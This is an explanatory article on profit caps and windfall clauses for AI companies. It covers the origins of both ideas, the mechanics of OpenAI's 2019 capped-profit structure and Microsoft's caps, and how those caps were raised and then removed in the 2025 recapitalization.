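# Profit caps and windfall clauses for AI companies

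## What are profit caps and windfall clauses, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Profit caps and windfall clauses both send part of a company's profits to charity if the company does extraordinarily well. A profit cap limits the total that each investor can receive, usually to a multiple of the sum invested, and gives the excess to a nonprofit. A windfall clause is a firm's binding promise, made in advance, to donate part of its profits if they become extremely large. Both ideas come up mostly in discussions of advanced AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted a profit cap in 2019 and removed it in 2025. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, gives the fullest account of windfall clauses.

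In an ordinary company, the profits ultimately belong to the shareholders. Each share entitles its holder to part of whatever the company pays out, and to part of the price if someone buys the company. Lenders, suppliers and staff are paid first, but their claims are mostly fixed. Shareholders have the residual claim, the right to whatever is left after all prior or capped claims are paid, which has no upper limit. A profit cap limits what investors can receive and moves the residual claim to a nonprofit, an organization that may earn money but has no owners to pay it to. A windfall clause leaves the residual claim with the shareholders but diverts part of the profits before shareholders receive them.

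### The worry about concentrated profits

Both devices respond to the possibility that a few AI companies could end up with an extreme share of the world's income. Ownership of capital is already concentrated, so profits reach far fewer people than wages do. If AI systems replace workers across most of the economy, money that firms now pay in wages would go to the owners of those systems instead. The AI industry may also have room for only a few firms. Once a system exists, serving another customer costs little, which favors large firms. If a system can apply what it learns in one field to another, companies that work in many fields also have an advantage.

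O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that economists disagree about how concentrated the industry will become. If skills transfer poorly between fields, AI might produce several separate monopolies rather than a single giant, and algorithms that need less data would weaken the advantage of the biggest firms. But the worry does not depend on mass unemployment. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe described a world in which most people still have jobs but much of the gain goes to shareholders, a small group within a small number of countries.

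The 2020 report measures extreme profits against gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services that the world produces in a year. A dollar figure would go out of date if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. As a rough threshold, the report counts annual profits of at least 1% of GWP as windfall profits. The International Monetary Fund's projection for 2026, as given in Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, is $123.6 trillion, so the threshold would now be about $1.24 trillion a year. O’Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached it. Apple, the second most profitable firm of 2018, earned about 0.06% of GWP that year. They call a windfall on this scale unlikely but not implausible, which seems fair, and the clause's design depends on it being unlikely.

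Governments could tax windfall profits instead, and the report grants that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and that states are probably better at making companies pay. But a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that levies it, and few countries are likely to host a windfall-earning firm. A company with trillions of dollars at stake could also fight a new tax very effectively, whereas a voluntary promise needs only the company's consent, given while the money is still hypothetical. The report admits that this second argument is weaker than it looks, since the company could use the same resources to fight the promise. It presents the clause as a complement to taxation.

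### From Bostrom's book to two working designs

American local governments that subsidize sports arenas sometimes insist on a "windfall clause", which gives the public a share if the owners later sell the team for a very large sum. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed a norm, the "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) only for the benefit of all humanity. A firm could follow this norm and still operate as a business by distributing its profits in the normal way up to a high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and sharing everything above that evenly among all people.

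Bostrom thought that such a promise would cost a firm almost nothing, because managers and investors do not plan around outcomes that remote. Humanity would get a valuable guarantee, "insofar as the commitments could be trusted". Bostrom mentions this qualification only in a parenthesis, but most of the later argument about windfall clauses concerns it.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018; first version 2016) gives reasons why people might agree to share the money before it exists. Nobody yet knows who will build the most advanced AI, or where, a situation the paper describes with the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance". For most people, extra money matters less the more they already have, so a guaranteed modest share is worth more to them than a small chance of an enormous one. Agreeing to share is then a kind of insurance. The paper also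 argues that sharing is fair, because if advanced AI is dangerous, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of it bears part of the risk and should get part of the benefit.

The paper also shows why a fairly small share could be enough. Paying $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people would cost about $304 trillion, far more than the whole world produces now. That would be only 5% of gross world product if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, depending on whether one adjusts for price differences between countries. The paper assumes this growth and does not forecast it. The insurance argument is also limited, because a firm that has pulled ahead of its rivals has much less reason to insure than one that cannot tell whether it will win.

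OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but by 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, which donors were not going to provide. In March of that year, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money, mostly stay out of management and can lose no more than their stake. The OpenAI nonprofit was the general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners with capped returns (100 times the investment for the first round of investors), and anything beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company.

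So the cap was primarily a way to raise money, and the nonprofit conceded to investors a limited claim on an organization that had previously had no investors. There was also concern about concentration. OpenAI said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a 2025 letter that the structure had made sense when a single dominant effort to build artificial general intelligence seemed possible.

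The windfall clause took shape over the same months. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that colleagues at Oxford had liked Bostrom's idea for some time but had held back because company directors owe duties to their shareholders, and it was unclear whether they could legally promise away so much profit. He started on that question as an intern in the summer of 2018, and the report appeared in January 2020. By then he was working at OpenAI, which also helped fund the report. The report cites OpenAI's cap as a precedent and lists a cap as a possible variant of the clause.

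It also softened Bostrom's version, which would have taken everything above a trillion dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest something closer to income tax, with a marginal rate (the rate on each additional dollar of profit) that rises in steps and never goes above 50% in their illustration, so the shareholders of a firm that has signed always gain when the firm earns more.

### Why the promise has to come early

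*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short paper that preceded the report, defines the clause as an "ex ante" commitment, meaning that it should be in force before any single AI firm has a serious prospect of windfall profits. In the paper's worked example, a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, in a world economy of $268 trillion. Under the paper's illustrative rates, the firm would then owe about $488 billion a year. Because distant payments are worth much less today, the paper reduces them by 10% for each year of waiting, then multiplies by the 1% chance. The expected cost in 2019 is $649 million. (The paper applies the 10% by multiplying by 0.9 each year. Dividing by 1.1, the textbook method, gives nearly $1.1 billion.) For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave $447 million in cash.

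The result depends almost entirely on the odds and the date. If the chance is 50% and the first payment is ten years away, the same formula gives roughly $850 billion, more than a thousand times as much. No board would sign that for the sake of goodwill, which is why the 2020 report calls the project time-sensitive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which formally models the idea with competing developers, relies on this too, because firms that join commit little of their expected revenue only if windfall is unlikely. Similarly, an investor who accepts a profit cap of 100 times the stake gives up only returns that hardly any investment ever reaches.

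Waiting until the money has arrived is a poor alternative. The 2020 report describes how Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits on uranium while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalization, the company offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because accepting would have drawn attention to the company's profits.

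An early promise is attractive mainly because it costs a firm little, but this is also its main weakness, since signing is then weak evidence about the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a firm's willingness to sign should fall as its chance of a windfall rises, so the firms most willing to sign may be those least likely ever to owe anything. If the unlikely windfall does arrive, a promise that cost a few hundred million dollars on paper becomes a bill for hundreds of billions a year. The firm that owes it will be one of the most powerful organizations in the world and will have a strong incentive to look for a way out.

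### How the two devices differ

OpenAI's 2019 structure and the 2020 proposal are the standard example of each device. They differ on five points.

| | Profit cap (OpenAI, 2019) | Windfall clause (2020 proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | An investor's total receipts reach the agreed limit | The firm's profits for one year pass a set fraction of GWP |
| Who is limited | Each investor and employee separately | The firm as a whole; no individual shareholder has a limit |
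| Who receives the money | The OpenAI nonprofit, which also controlled the company | A distributor, meaning a body that takes in the donations and passes them on |
| Legal instrument | The partnership's agreements with investors and employees | A contract between the distributor and the signatory, the firm that has agreed to the clause |
| Who can change it | The partners, with the nonprofit's board in control | The signatory and the distributor, by agreement |

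The second row matters for inequality between individuals. Once investors reach a cap, they gain nothing from further profits, however large. Under a windfall clause, shareholders always keep a share of further profits, so a lucky few could end up with half of an enormous fortune. O'Keefe and colleagues favored caps on this point because they address such inequality more directly, but saw a drawback in creating an odd class of shareholders who could receive no further dividends.

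On the last row, OpenAI warned at the start that "we may update our implementation as the world changes." The nonprofit stood to receive the excess and also controlled the company, so the cap depended on a single board. As a safeguard, only board members without a financial stake could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. A windfall clause gives an outside distributor the right to the money, and a contract normally changes only if both sides agree, so the protection depends heavily on how independent the distributor is. Under the 2020 report's proposal, a signatory could also ask an independent body to rule that a suitable new tax should replace the clause.

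A company can reach its profit cap while its profits are still far too small to trigger a windfall clause. Suppose a company called Tern raises $10 million under a cap of ten times the investment and also signs a windfall clause that starts at 1% of GWP. Tern makes $50 million a year and pays all of it out. After two years its investors have received their $100 million, and from the third year on everything goes to the nonprofit. Tern's profits would have to be about 25,000 times larger to reach the windfall clause's threshold.

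Now suppose Tern had needed $500 billion to start. Under the same ten-times cap, its investors can receive up to $5 trillion. In its first good year, Tern makes $2.5 trillion, about 2% of GWP. Under the report's illustrative rates, it immediately owes the distributor about $260 billion. The investors take the rest and are still less than halfway to their cap, so the nonprofit gets nothing that year or the next.

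Even with the original $10 million, the clause can take effect before the cap. If Tern makes $2.5 trillion and reinvests everything left after the donation, it owes the donation because the clause applies to earnings. The cap has no effect yet, because it limits only payouts to investors and they have received nothing.

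## How did OpenAI's 2019 profit cap work?

OpenAI's March 2019 announcement outlined the profit cap but gave few of the numbers. Most of the numbers come from deal documents that Fortune saw in early 2023 and from a lawsuit that made many private terms public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, sued in 2024 over its turn toward profit. The jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

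The strongest source is a January 2026 ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, available as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It sets out facts that neither side disputed unless she noted otherwise. The journalist Alex Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes further terms from a filing by Musk's lawyers, who wanted the deal to look generous to investors. OpenAI has never published a full list of who held capped claims and how large each claim was.

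### Who controlled the company

Investors and employees accepted the nonprofit's control and signed agreements that put the OpenAI Charter (the organization's published statement of principles) ahead of their own returns, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake." Their paperwork began with a warning in a large purple box. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors then received less or nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritize safety.

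Investors had no guarantee that their returns would come close to the cap. The board decided whether to make payouts, and only members without a financial stake could vote on them. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes at any one time. In March 2019 the board had eight members, three of them employees. One of the other five was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which members held stakes.

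Investors had no vote on management decisions (Fortune, 2025). This was less restrictive for Microsoft, which became by far the largest investor. Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, acknowledged at the 2026 trial that the company had at one point supplied 98% of the for-profit's capital and held effective approval rights over major transactions. He also testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request, GeekWire reported.

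After setting up the partnership, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit into the for-profit. The nonprofit's main assets were then its control of the company and its claim on any profits left after everyone else had reached their caps.

### A separate cap for each partner

OpenAI negotiated a cap with each limited partner in advance, and no single multiple covered the whole company. The often-cited 100x cap was for the first round of investors, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as the risk fell.

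Under the cap, someone who invested $10 million in the first round could receive up to $1 billion, according to an example TechCrunch published at the time.

Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, was one of the first-round investors. Its founder, Vinod Khosla, said in *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) that the firm invested $50 million at a $1 billion valuation, for 5% of the company. If the 100-fold cap applied to the whole investment, the firm could receive at most $5 billion.

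Microsoft invested later and on different terms. The January 2026 ruling gives the sum and the cap for each of its three main investments:

| Date | Microsoft invested | Microsoft could receive up to | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

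OpenAI also agreed to raise the 2023 cap by 20% a year from January 2025.

Several independent sources report the $92 billion total. Fortune (2023) found it in the deal documents three years before the ruling. GeekWire reported that Musk's lawyers questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the trial about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a $92 billion return. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the figure as a target. It was also the most Microsoft could receive before the yearly increases began, since it equals the sum of the three caps.

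OpenAI lowered the multiples for later investments as it had promised, at least for Microsoft. But those investments were so much larger that the total investors could receive ahead of the nonprofit still grew. Microsoft's multiple in 2023 was less than a third of its 2019 multiple, yet its cap in dollars was three times as high. Working out how long the nonprofit would have to wait requires both the multiples and the sums invested, and in 2019 the public had only the 100-fold figure for the first round. According to Musk's lawyers, OpenAI left Microsoft's 20-fold cap out of its public announcement at Microsoft's request.

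### The payment order

The caps limited how much each partner could receive, and the payment order determined how long investors, employees and the nonprofit would each wait for their distributions. In 2019 OpenAI said only that any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The most detailed account concerns the terms of January 2023, when OpenAI Global, LLC had already succeeded OpenAI LP as the vehicle for investors. Fortune's documents cover the first two steps below, and the filing that Heath quotes covers the third.

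1. The "first close partners" get back the money they invested. Fortune could not establish who they were, but they may have been the earliest investors, such as Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation.
2. Microsoft receives 75% of profits until it has recovered the sum it invested, $13 billion.
3. Microsoft's share falls to 49%, and the nonprofit receives 2%. The remaining 49% presumably goes to other investors and to employees. This continues until outside investors have received all their capped returns, which Musk's lawyers put at $261 billion in total.
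4. The nonprofit receives everything from then on.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler describes the same sequence for Microsoft, with 75% first and 49% afterward.

If OpenAI had paid out $20 billion in profits every year under these terms, Microsoft would have recovered its $13 billion within the first year, once profits reached about $17 billion. At 49%, it would then have needed another $161 billion of profits to reach its $92 billion cap, which would have happened toward the end of the ninth year. By then the nonprofit would have received about $3 billion. This estimate ignores the small first step and the yearly increase in Microsoft's cap.

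The other investors would still be short of their caps. At $20 billion a year, investors would need more than 13 years to collect $261 billion, even if nothing in the third step went to employees, and the nonprofit would have received about $5 billion by then. After that, it would receive the full $20 billion every year. Nearly all the value of the nonprofit's claim depended on OpenAI being enormously profitable for a long time.

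The total of the capped claims is less certain than Microsoft's part. The judge, citing testimony from OpenAI's representative, wrote that the partnership's cap was "north of $250 billion" and that the nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after that. Fortune's documents listed $92 billion for Microsoft and up to $150 billion for venture investors, or $242 billion together. Both totals are close to the $261 billion in the filing, but the judge's figure is for the 2019 partnership and the filing's is for the 2023 agreement.

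It is also hard to account for a total above $250 billion with the known investments of 2019. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that he learned at a dinner with Altman in late 2018 that OpenAI was raising $500 million. At 100 times their investment, investors in that round could receive $50 billion, and Microsoft could receive another $20 billion from its first investment. The rest presumably came from employees' claims or an allowance for later investors, but no public source gives a breakdown.

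According to the filing, Scott also told Nadella after the same dinner that OpenAI's new structure offered returns "capped at $500B", with the balance going to the charity. The filing and the ruling both put the limit on returns from Microsoft's first $1 billion at $20 billion, so Heath is wrong to present $500 billion as that limit. Scott was more likely describing a combined cap for all investors. If the judge's figure is correct, OpenAI had roughly halved that cap by the time it signed the final terms.

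OpenAI was not close to making any of these payments when Microsoft agreed to the 2023 terms. It had projected a loss of more than $508 million for 2022, according to the documents that Fortune saw. Fortune noted that venture investors might get money sooner by selling their stakes than by waiting for profits.

### What employees held

OpenAI's staff had capped returns too. Most technology startups pay staff partly in shares or options to buy shares. OpenAI instead offered "profit participation units", which entitled the holder to part of the for-profit subsidiary's future profits, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, which cites the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi. Investors had also bought a share of the subsidiary's profits rather than ordinary equity in OpenAI.

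The terms for employees are much less well documented than those for Microsoft. The 2019 announcement did not specify a multiple for employees. According to unofficial accounts of job offers, the cap was ten times the units' value when OpenAI granted them, so an employee granted $2 million of units could receive at most $20 million. The multiple may have changed over time or differed between employees.

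As long as OpenAI had no profits to share, employees could get cash only by selling to outside investors. In late 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from roughly 400 current and former employees, at a price that valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Only people who had held their units for more than two years could sell. Fortune called the units "restricted stock units", the usual name for shares that a company promises to staff, but it is unclear how they related to the profit participation units.

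A cap on payouts should also limit the resale price. If a unit can never pay more than $100, nobody has a reason to buy it for $150 unless they expect OpenAI to raise the cap or the sale gives the buyer a new one. The venture investors in early 2023 were buying units from employees, and Fortune reported that they could receive up to $150 billion. It did not report what they were paying, so the multiple they could earn is unknown. It is also unknown what happened to a seller's cap when units changed hands.

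### Was 100 times too high to matter?

OpenAI gave two reasons for setting the first cap so high, one of which was risk. An investor with a 1% chance of receiving 100 times the stake, and a 99% chance of losing it all, only breaks even on average. Investing in OpenAI was risky in 2019. Khosla said that his $50 million investment was twice as large as any initial investment he had made in 40 years, and that he apologized to his own backers in a letter explaining how "foolhardy" the deal looked.

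The other reason was that OpenAI expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. If it owed them $250 billion, two orders of magnitude more would be $25 trillion, about a fifth of what the world now produces in a year. Investors' capped returns would be a small part of that. However, the nonprofit had a claim on OpenAI's profits, not on all the value OpenAI created. If AI made the world $25 trillion richer but competition kept prices low, most of that gain would go to customers, and the nonprofit might receive very little.

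Critics doubted that the cap was a real limit. TechCrunch wrote that some people saw the structure as "limited" in name only and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times would have achieved many of the same goals. Vice wrote sarcastically of "extremely modest financial 'caps'". Irpan took a milder view in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a blog post he drafted the day after the announcement. He wrote that a 100-fold return was comparable to that of an early investment in a really good startup, but lower than the very best startups have returned. He also summarized critics' questions, including how anyone could know that 100 would not later become 1,000.

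Microsoft accepted a 20-fold cap four months later, which is some evidence for TechCrunch's suggestion. But Microsoft was also buying the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a one-year exclusive license to commercialize one of its models, among other things. A venture fund got none of these, so it might have insisted on a higher multiple.

In an internal email quoted by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft's chief financial officer wrote that the 20-fold cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic." At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about his earlier testimony that capped investor profits were compatible with keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. Musk replied, "It depends on how high," according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

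OpenAI's later valuations make it possible to test the claim that a 100-fold cap would hardly ever bind. Khosla Ventures bought 5% of OpenAI when it was worth $1 billion. If it had kept that 5%, its stake would have reached the $5 billion cap when OpenAI was worth $100 billion. But an investor's percentage shrinks whenever the company issues shares to others, so the last column below gives the smallest stake that would still have been worth $5 billion.

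| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Value of a 5% stake | Stake worth $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $157 billion | $7.9 billion | 3.2% |
| October 2025 | about $500 billion | $25 billion | 1.0% |
| May 2026 | $852 billion | $42.6 billion | 0.6% |

(The October 2025 valuation follows from OpenAI's statement that Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion.)

At the 2024 valuation, whether a first-round investor's stake was worth more than the cap depends on how much the stake had shrunk. By May 2026, it would have had to lose almost nine-tenths of its original percentage to be worth less than the cap. Microsoft's stake shrank far less in the funding rounds shortly before October 2025, from 32.5% to about 27%, so a first-round investor's stake would very probably have been worth more than the cap, at least on paper.

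The same holds for Microsoft, whose shares were worth about $135 billion in October 2025. Its original caps totaled $92 billion. The first yearly increase would have raised that total to $104 billion, or to $110 billion if it applied to all three investments.

This test has a weakness, since a valuation is only what buyers will pay for a claim on future profits. If OpenAI never makes those profits, investors never reach their caps. The valuations from October 2025 onward are also for shares without a cap, which are worth more than capped ones. But buyers pay less than a dollar today for a dollar they expect in ten years, so to justify a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would eventually have to earn considerably more than that for its owners, while the first-round caps were fixed in dollars.

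Critics in 2019 seem to have been wrong that the cap's multiple was too high to matter. OpenAI's valuation rose more than 100-fold in under six years, and the cap came to stand between the people subject to it and tens of billions of dollars. The critics had a better case about the nonprofit, which would have had to wait until others had received roughly $250 billion. OpenAI removed the caps long before it had paid out close to that amount.

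## How was OpenAI's cap loosened and then removed?

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI changed its caps twice. In 2023 it agreed to let them grow every year, and in October 2025 it replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. OpenAI announced the second change itself, but the first became public through the press.

### The 20% annual rise

After OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reported that, "thanks to a rule change", the 100-fold cap would rise by 20% a year starting in 2025. The Information, a technology news site, also reported the increase in 2023. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI neither discussed nor acknowledged the change. In January 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers confirmed the increase for Microsoft's 2023 investment.

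Microsoft's terms already included the cap increase when Altman described OpenAI's safeguards to Congress in May 2023. He testified that profits for investors and employees were "capped by binding legal commitments" and that the nonprofit kept all the residual value. His list of safeguards, which does not mention caps that grow, appears in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and others opposing the company's restructuring.

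After n annual increases of 20%, a 100-fold cap becomes 100 × 1.2ⁿ if the increases compound, or 100 × (1 + 0.2n) if each is 20% of the original cap.

| Number of increases | Cap if the rise compounds | Cap if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120-fold | 120-fold |
| 5 | 249-fold | 200-fold |
| 10 | 619-fold | 300-fold |
| 20 | 3,834-fold | 500-fold |

The Economist did not specify which method applied. Better evidence came out in May 2026, when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Nadella about the January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. Under the memo, the $92 billion target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported Molo's remark that the 20% increases would have more than doubled this sum in less than four years. At 20% a year, an amount doubles in about 3.8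 years with compounding and in five years without it. Adding inflation would reduce the five years to less than four only if it ran above 5%.

The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* also describes the increase as compounding. So the 100-fold cap would probably have passed 600-fold around 2034, although the evidence is a lawyer's remark and press summaries, not the contract itself.

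A compounding rise would also have undone OpenAI's practice of offering later investors lower multiples. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that by 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", apparently for new investments. Microsoft's sixfold cap from 2023 would have exceeded its 20-fold cap from 2019 after seven increases.

Every increase made the nonprofit wait longer. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion before everyone reached their targets. Luciano-Adams reported that this total included a $6.08 billion target for the nonprofit, which was 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued the nonprofit's intellectual property. That is about 2.2% of the total, which probably explains why the nonprofit was due 2% of profits while investors were still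 collecting. Anything above the nonprofit's target would have come from the residual, and Schizer pointed out that the annual increases would reduce the residual.

At modest profits, there might never have been a residual. Suppose OpenAI paid out $20 billion a year. Once Microsoft had recovered its investment, its 49% share would bring in $9.8 billion a year, but a 20% annual rise on its $60 billion cap from 2023 would add $12 billion in the first year. If the rise applied to the full cap and not just the unpaid part, Microsoft would get further from its limit every year. With fixed caps, the same payouts would have taken Microsoft to its limit in about nine years.

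OpenAI was also unlikely to start paying out soon. It expected to burn $115 billion in cash by the end of 2029, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely. If the rise compounded and applied to everyone's target, five increases would have raised the $275 billion to about $684 billion by 2030.

A cap that keeps growing faster than the company's payouts eventually stops limiting them. Some growth can be justified, since investors in a company that reinvests everything have to wait for their returns, but 20% a year is generous compensation for waiting.

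### Money that depended on a new structure

Investors in the next rounds were not satisfied with a rising cap and wanted OpenAI to simplify its capital structure. If it did not, some could withhold money they had promised or demand repayment with interest, according to an April 2025 OpenAI court filing quoted in Not for Private Gain. Investors could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion across the two most recent rounds, according to Obsolete.

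SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the clearest account of such a condition. On March 31, 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, including $10 billion that it planned to pass on to co-investors. The deal valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. OpenAI would get the first $10 billion in April. In December, it would get up to $30 billion more if it had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise it would get only $10 billion more.

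An "economic waterfall" is the order in which payments are made. If OpenAI had kept its old waterfall, it would have lost up to $20 billion, half of the funding round. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* (2025) gives a smaller loss of $10 billion, from $30 billion to $20 billion, apparently because it counts only SoftBank's own money and not its co-investors' share.

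At this stage, SoftBank bought rights that would convert into preferred shares in a new company once OpenAI met the condition. If someone later bought that company, SoftBank would get its investment back before common shareholders received anything. If the company went public, the preferred shares would convert into common stock.

Accounts differ on what investors demanded. Obsolete reported that investors could reclaim their money if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's filing referred instead to its capital structure, and SoftBank's announcement referred to the order of payments. OpenAI could in principle change either while leaving the nonprofit in control. SoftBank is the best source for its own terms because it signed the agreement and was informing its shareholders about it.

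### From the first plan to the closing

On December 27, 2024, three months before the SoftBank deal, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC can pay shareholders without limit but must weigh their interests against a stated public benefit. OpenAI's PBC would have ordinary shares and "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

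The plan did not explicitly say that the caps would be removed, but ordinary shares do not normally have caps. Fortune (2024) wrote that any limit on investor returns was likely to change.

In April 2025, the letter Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Its signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, both economists, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist. The letter listed six safeguards at risk, including the rule that profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. In a table showing whether each safeguard would survive, the entry for this rule was "Rumored no".

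On May 5, after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) gave up part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would control the new PBC as well as own a large block of its shares. In a letter to employees included in the announcement, Altman confirmed that the caps would end. OpenAI would move from its "complex capped-profit structure" to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He wrote that the old structure had suited a single dominant effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not a world with many great AGI companies. Not for Private Gain (2025), an update by several of the signatories to their letter, changed the entry for the caps from "Rumored no" to "No".

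The change took almost six more months to complete, partly because Microsoft and the attorneys general could each block it. On October 28, 2025, Microsoft agreed to the deal in return for a 27% stake and new partnership terms. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's said his office would not oppose the plan in court, Fortune reported.

The same day, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the recapitalization was complete. The OpenAI nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the company's value rises far enough. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI describes the Foundation's holding as "conventional equity", and all stockholders share in any increase in the company's value in proportion to their holdings. The Foundation no longer has a separate claim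 to profits above a certain level.

SoftBank and its co-investors then paid the larger amount. SoftBank made its own final payment on December 26, five days before the original deadline, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). After that payment, SoftBank owned about 11% of OpenAI.

### OpenAI's reasons and the objections

OpenAI's most concrete reason was its need for capital. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion. By December 2024 it was citing the hundreds of billions that major companies were investing in AI, and wrote that investors "at this scale of capital, need conventional equity". Altman wrote in his May 2025 letter that serving all of humanity might eventually take trillions.

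Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago who signed the open letter, disagreed. Obsolete quotes his argument that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". That may be true, but OpenAI was giving later investors much lower caps at much higher valuations. If an investor buys in when OpenAI is worth $300 billion, with a cap of five times the investment, the investment reaches its limit when OpenAI is worth $1.5 trillion, ignoring dilution. An investor who could still lose everything might well refuse those terms.

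Some direct evidence also suggests that the structure put investors off. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of its nonprofit governance, according to Obsolete. But OpenAI was arguing for the restructuring at the time, and it had signed the contracts whose deadlines made the change urgent. SoftBank had also committed $20 billion even if the payment order stayed the same. The old structure probably made it harder to raise money, but this does not show that OpenAI could not have raised enough.

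Altman's second reason was that OpenAI now had many competitors. Soon after OpenAI created the caps, he had said that the company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that humanity could ever reach, and that this should not belong to one group of investors. If several companies build AGI, competition should hold down each one's profits, so there is less need for a cap to stop one group of investors from capturing so much.

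Lovely replied in Obsolete that caps would then cost investors nothing, so nobody should mind keeping them. If investors were pushing to remove the caps, they presumably saw a real chance of reaching them.

This reply overlooks a middle case. By October 2025 OpenAI had very probably outgrown its first-round caps, but it still had strong rivals. Investors could therefore consistently believe that no company would dominate and that the caps would cost them money. OpenAI could have dealt with this by raising the caps, for example to a combined $10 trillion. That limit would have cost investors almost nothing if many AI companies succeeded, and if one company did come to dominate, everything above the limit would still have gone to the nonprofit. Altman does not discuss this option in his letter.

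Altman had also given a reason for the caps that applies even when a company has strong rivals. In a 2021 interview quoted in Not for Private Gain, he said that with very powerful AI "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely".

OpenAI's remaining reason was simplicity, and the old arrangement was certainly complicated. In its court filing, OpenAI argued that its competitors could offer investors and staff conventional equity, which was more familiar than its own capped interests. Ordinary shares are also easier to sell on a stock exchange. But Lovely found it hard to imagine that the complexity bothered investors more than the caps did. He is probably right, because a single cap for everyone would also have been much simpler, and OpenAI did not propose one.

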